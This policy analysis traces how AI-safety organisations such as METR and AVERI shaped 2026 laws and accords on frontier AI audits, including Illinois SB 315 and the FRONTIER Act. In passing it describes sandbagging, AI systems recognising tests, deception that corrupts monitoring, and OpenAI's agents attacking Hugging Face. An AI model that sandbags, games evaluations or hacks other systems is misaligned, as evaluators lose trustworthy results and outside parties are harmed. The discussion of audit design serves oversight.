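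Its rules on releases will matter most. If they could require a member to delay a model until it had fixed a problem found by an outside evaluator, evaluators would gain a power no company has yet given them. The three founders seem unlikely to agree to this at the start, since Anthropic has just withdrawn a promise to stop itself.

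## Do governments act on their warnings?

A government could give outside evaluators power over AI releases, which no AI company has granted them. It could also read their reports and change nothing, so readership is evidence only of attention. Officials who consult an organisation about a draft rule, or pay it for technical help, clearly want its advice but may not follow it. A law is the best evidence that a government has acted, though tracing the law's ideas to their source takes further evidence.

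### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's best-known reader is JD Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", according to Metacast's machine transcript of the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. That guest was Kokotajlo, and Axios identifies the paper as *AI 2027*.

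Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He thought the American government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped the Pope would. He worried mainly about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, and about a collapse of cybersecurity. He expected AI to change jobs fairly slowly, as cash machines had changed the work of bank tellers.

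*AI 2027* was written by people who want a slowdown, so this answer looks like a failure for them. But Vance did treat a pause as an open question, whereas American politicians usually assume that the country has to beat China. It's hard to say whether *AI 2027* had anything to do with that, because he didn't explain what he had thought before he read it, and the story includes a race with China that some readers could take as a reason to hurry.

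There is no good evidence that any policy followed. Thirteen months after Vance's interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. The administration did become more cautious that June, when it issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts these with the free hand the administration had first given the companies. But both documents came more than a year after the interview and concerned security, which had many other advocates in Washington.

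### METR's work for governments

METR's contract with the European AI Office is more substantial. The office supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act and can demand information from companies. METR advises it on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The office would be acting on that advice if it used one of METR's methods in a rule or an enforcement decision, but the contract alone doesn't establish that it has.

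The UK's AI Security Institute, one of METR's partners and funders, tests models itself. Some of METR's ideas may therefore reach British ministers under the institute's name, and outsiders could not tell that they came from METR.

In the United States, METR belongs to the consortium run by the standards agency NIST and to the California Cybersecurity Task Force. These memberships give METR a way to reach officials, but they require almost nothing of the governments. The NIST consortium began in 2024 with more than 200 members, including leading AI companies, so membership is very weak evidence of influence.

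METR may soon have a better opening in Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to assess the causes quickly and advise Congress, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. METR had just done this kind of work on the Hugging Face attack, so the caucus seems likely to consult it.

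### AVERI's four levels of assurance

AVERI has concentrated on legislation and on defining what an audit should involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence others can place in their conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor has to rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor would probably miss |
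|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model, tested from outside, with some internal documents and interviews | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that only expert testing brings out |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
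| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At Level 1, the auditor can switch a model's safety filters on and off, read its reasoning and run private tests for dangerous abilities. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor learns little about the rest of the company, and the finding goes out of date quickly.

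A Level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check that the company ran them as described. The auditor also checks whether staff followed the release rules in practice, and whether the model on sale is the one the auditor examined. The auditor uses access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in tests. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the wider difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests.

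Audits at Levels 1 and 2 are good at finding mistakes and carelessness, but they depend on the company not seriously trying to deceive anyone. Level 3 depends on this much less. The auditor follows important decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. Even so, a very suspicious government would not rely on the result when the stakes were extremely high.

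Level 4 is for a government that needs to check whether another is keeping an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, for example, each would need to know that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model. Several independent teams would inspect data centres at short notice, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who revealed hidden computing power. The computers would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Governments would probably have to take part, because private auditors lack the authority to do all this and can't see classified information.

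The paper recommends Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. It describes Level 3 as very difficult at present and Level 4 as infeasible, but gives 2027 as a possible date for both with heavy investment. That timeline now looks optimistic. METR's access to Anthropic probably comes closest to Level 2, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gave evaluators less access.

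The co-authors include three METR employees, as well as employees of Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, both of which fund AVERI. So when METR, AVERI and Fathom all recommend outside verification, legislators are hearing from people who have already worked on the idea together.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, doesn't guarantee even Level 1. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act as rules that mostly leave developers to assess and describe themselves.

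SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Developers can't punish employees who work on safety for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules meet some of the demands in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. The letter may have helped, but American laws often protect whistleblowers, so legislators probably didn't need former OpenAI staff to suggest it.

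The law does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report, which is an important gap for founder organisations. An employee who told METR about the same danger would have to rely on another law or on the company's permission.

SB 53's findings cite different advisers, the Joint California Policy Working Group, an official expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The clearest influence on the first of these state laws therefore came through the ordinary advisory system.

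Two other Californian bills of 2025 dealt with verification more directly. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. SB 813, which Fathom backed, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and in its original form it would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. As drafted that year, neither bill would have required frontier developers to have an audit, because AB 1405 regulated the auditors and SB 813 made certification voluntary.

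### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers will have to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

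The law otherwise closely follows the Californian and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results, and requires the company's framework to cover models it uses only internally (official summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

An auditor who checks whether staff follow the company's framework will be doing part of the work of Level 2. But the framework belongs to the company, and many existing ones are so vague that they would be hard to break, so an auditor could truthfully certify compliance with a weak policy. A yearly audit is also slow by AVERI's standards, since the paper warns that a conclusion about a changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

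Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A $1 million Level 2 audit would cost the smallest company covered 0.2% of its revenue. The shortage of standards and auditors is a better objection. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for this work, yet companies would face fines of up to $3 million. AVERI, which exists because of this shortage, largely agrees about the problem but draws the opposite conclusion. A 2028 deadline gives people more reason to train as auditors than voluntary audits would.

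### Who got the Illinois law passed?

The most visible outside advocate was Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supports AI safety laws. He complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". In committee he argued that three leading companies had reported in their safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The companies' admissions were probably more persuasive to legislators than a warning from METR would have been, because nobody could dismiss them as critics' fears.

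METR and AVERI are relevant here mainly as possible auditors. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Wisor said companies might hire the four big accounting firms, or members of a forum of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI. This is a mild conflict of interest, since an organisation that recommends compulsory audits may later sell them. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, so it would have to change that policy or audit them at its donors' expense.

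Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported the bill while trade associations opposed it. The Republican leader in the state Senate doubted whether the auditing process was clear enough, and later amendments satisfied some of his party (Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House then passed the bill unanimously. OpenAI's support must have made the bill easier to vote for, and it is also a sign that the company expected the law to cause it little trouble.

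However, METR can claim credit for part of all three state laws, which require a company to publish a framework explaining how it will measure dangerous abilities and respond to them. The framework closely resembles the frontier safety policy that METR's team devised in 2023. Anthropic and its competitors adopted such policies long before the states made something similar compulsory.

So many others had taken up the idea by then that METR can't claim the laws as its own. Legislators mostly copied what the companies already did, but without METR's proposal there might have been no common practice to copy. By persuading a company first, METR has probably had a larger effect on legislation than any other founder organisation.

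### The White House accord

President Trump has opposed laws to slow AI down. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, Trump wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

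Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed on internal controls, a team to check them, outside assessment and oversight by a committee of each company's board. For the outside assessment, the companies would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to determine whether the controls operate as intended (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

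So the president endorsed AVERI's central idea, at least in name. But the accord sets no minimum access and no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company could keep this promise with a short Level 1 exercise. The auditor's question is also narrow, since controls can operate exactly as the company intended and still be too weak.

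Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Signing it was therefore consistent with what he had written two weeks earlier. He accepted outside audits, but on terms that required nothing from the companies beyond what they had offered and nothing from the government. However, Congress could cite the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

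The companies seem more likely than AVERI to have put the auditor clause in the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded evaluators earlier that month. AVERI, METR and others had spent years making the idea respectable, but their influence on the accord was at best indirect.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would do much more. It began on 4 June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also reports fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. On paper, that access goes beyond Level 2, but periodic visits would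 fall short of the continuous monitoring in Level 3.

The idea of requiring audits came from a state. Of the laws the draft borrowed from, only the Illinois one required them, so DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls it the closest parallel. IAPP's *A view from DC* also says it was probably no coincidence that the draft came so soon after the Illinois legislature's vote.

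After seven weeks of collecting comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under this version, the government would license independent verification organisations and could revoke their licences for poor work. A new under secretary of commerce would receive incident reports. The commerce secretary could also restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Evaluators who found something alarming could then report it to officials with the power to stop the company, which they cannot do now.

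#### Did AVERI influence the text?

AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and said that it "incorporates a lot of the feedback" from the groups that had commented on the draft. It still wanted clearer provisions on auditing and asked Congress not to override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes both AVERI and its director of US policy, Nat Purser, who had worried about the earlier draft.

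This is good evidence that the sponsors consulted AVERI and fair evidence that they took its advice, because they changed the bill in ways AVERI wanted, narrowing its override of state laws and tightening its auditing rules. But Encode AI, the Institute for Law & AI and several others had also commented, and a press release designed to display support is weak evidence of whose comments led to which changes.

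Fathom also claims credit for the independent verification model, which it says it "developed and championed" (Fathom, 2026). The bill's licensed, competing verifiers resemble Fathom's proposals more than AVERI's levels, which the bill as introduced doesn't clearly adopt. Fathom was not founded by former AI company staff in the way AVERI was, so it would be wrong to credit the whole idea to people who left OpenAI.

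#### Where the bill stands

The bill is not law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

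Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems with little human involvement. METR's report may have influenced these additions, since it covered Anthropic's accelerating research and had come out on 5 November. But Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing the same subject publicly for months, so Trahan would need to name the report before anyone could say with confidence that she had acted on it.

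Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Trahan may therefore still need Obernolte's support.

### What caused the measures of 2026?

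Four explanations compete: warnings from outside organisations, incidents, company lobbying and public resignations. The dates rule out some of them.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Had already happened | Came too late to be a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in May, signed on 6 July | AVERI's paper, the Californian and New York laws, OpenAI's support | The Hugging Face attack, the September resignations |
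| Federal discussion draft | 4 June | The vote in Illinois | The Hugging Face attack, the September resignations |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Seven weeks of comments, OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | The September resignations, Amodei's essay |
| White House accord | 29 September | All of these | METR's report on research speed |

Neither the attack nor the September resignations can explain why Illinois made audits compulsory, or why the federal draft copied it. People were already arguing for audits, a large developer was willing to accept them, and two states had provided a template. Outside organisations, including AVERI, had helped to supply the arguments. Their influence looks most plausible here, though it's impossible to measure.

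The incidents explain later measures better than the warnings do. Two House members who announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September cited the Hugging Face attack, and in the bill they ask NIST for guidelines on finding and controlling AI agents. The accord's promise that models will not hack other systems also followed disclosures by three of its signatories. But METR and Redwood Research had made the Hugging Face attack better known and better understood, so a politician who reacts to 700 agents attacking another company is also reacting to an outside organisation's finding about it.

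Company lobbying probably explains which measures were acceptable. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. Measures that only the advocates wanted did much worse. The AI Futures Project's 2040 plan would need an agreement with China to slow down, and the president had ridiculed the idea of slowing down at all.

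The evidence that governments act on warnings is weakest for resignations, which can draw a lot of attention within a week but don't give legislators a proposal to vote on. WLRN reports that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic added to the pressure on Congress in September, alongside the chief executives' calls for a slower pace. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, replied that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House had only a week left before its break for the elections.

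Voter concern is a fifth explanation, at least for what happens next. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than AI itself. New members of Congress will still feel they have to do something about AI, and AVERI and Fathom have draft provisions ready for them.

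### Are states taking advice that Washington declines?

Governments do act on them to some extent. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes what is in effect a national framework, created by the states rather than the federal government. The states acted against the president's wishes. In December 2025 he had ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

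This resembles the way states turned to medical societies for vaccine guidance in 2025, but those states had a more urgent need and a ready-made schedule to adopt, while Illinois had no federal audit of AI companies to replace. Illinois borrowed the general idea of an audit, and nobody has shown that it took the details from a founder organisation.

Trust in the rival vaccine advice mostly followed party lines, whereas every Republican who voted in the Illinois House supported SB 315. That is encouraging for organisations that want both parties to listen to them, but it may also mean that the law requires little. A bill with Level 3 audits would be a much harder test of bipartisan support.

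State AI laws can help people in other states more than state medical rules can. A vaccine schedule in California does nothing for a child in Texas, but an AI company has the same management and often the same models everywhere, so one thorough audit for Illinois could inform every other government. More states may follow Illinois, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. But Congress can override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties. If Congress passed that version and then let the Act's audit rules lapse or go unenforced, the states would have lost much of their power to fill the gap.
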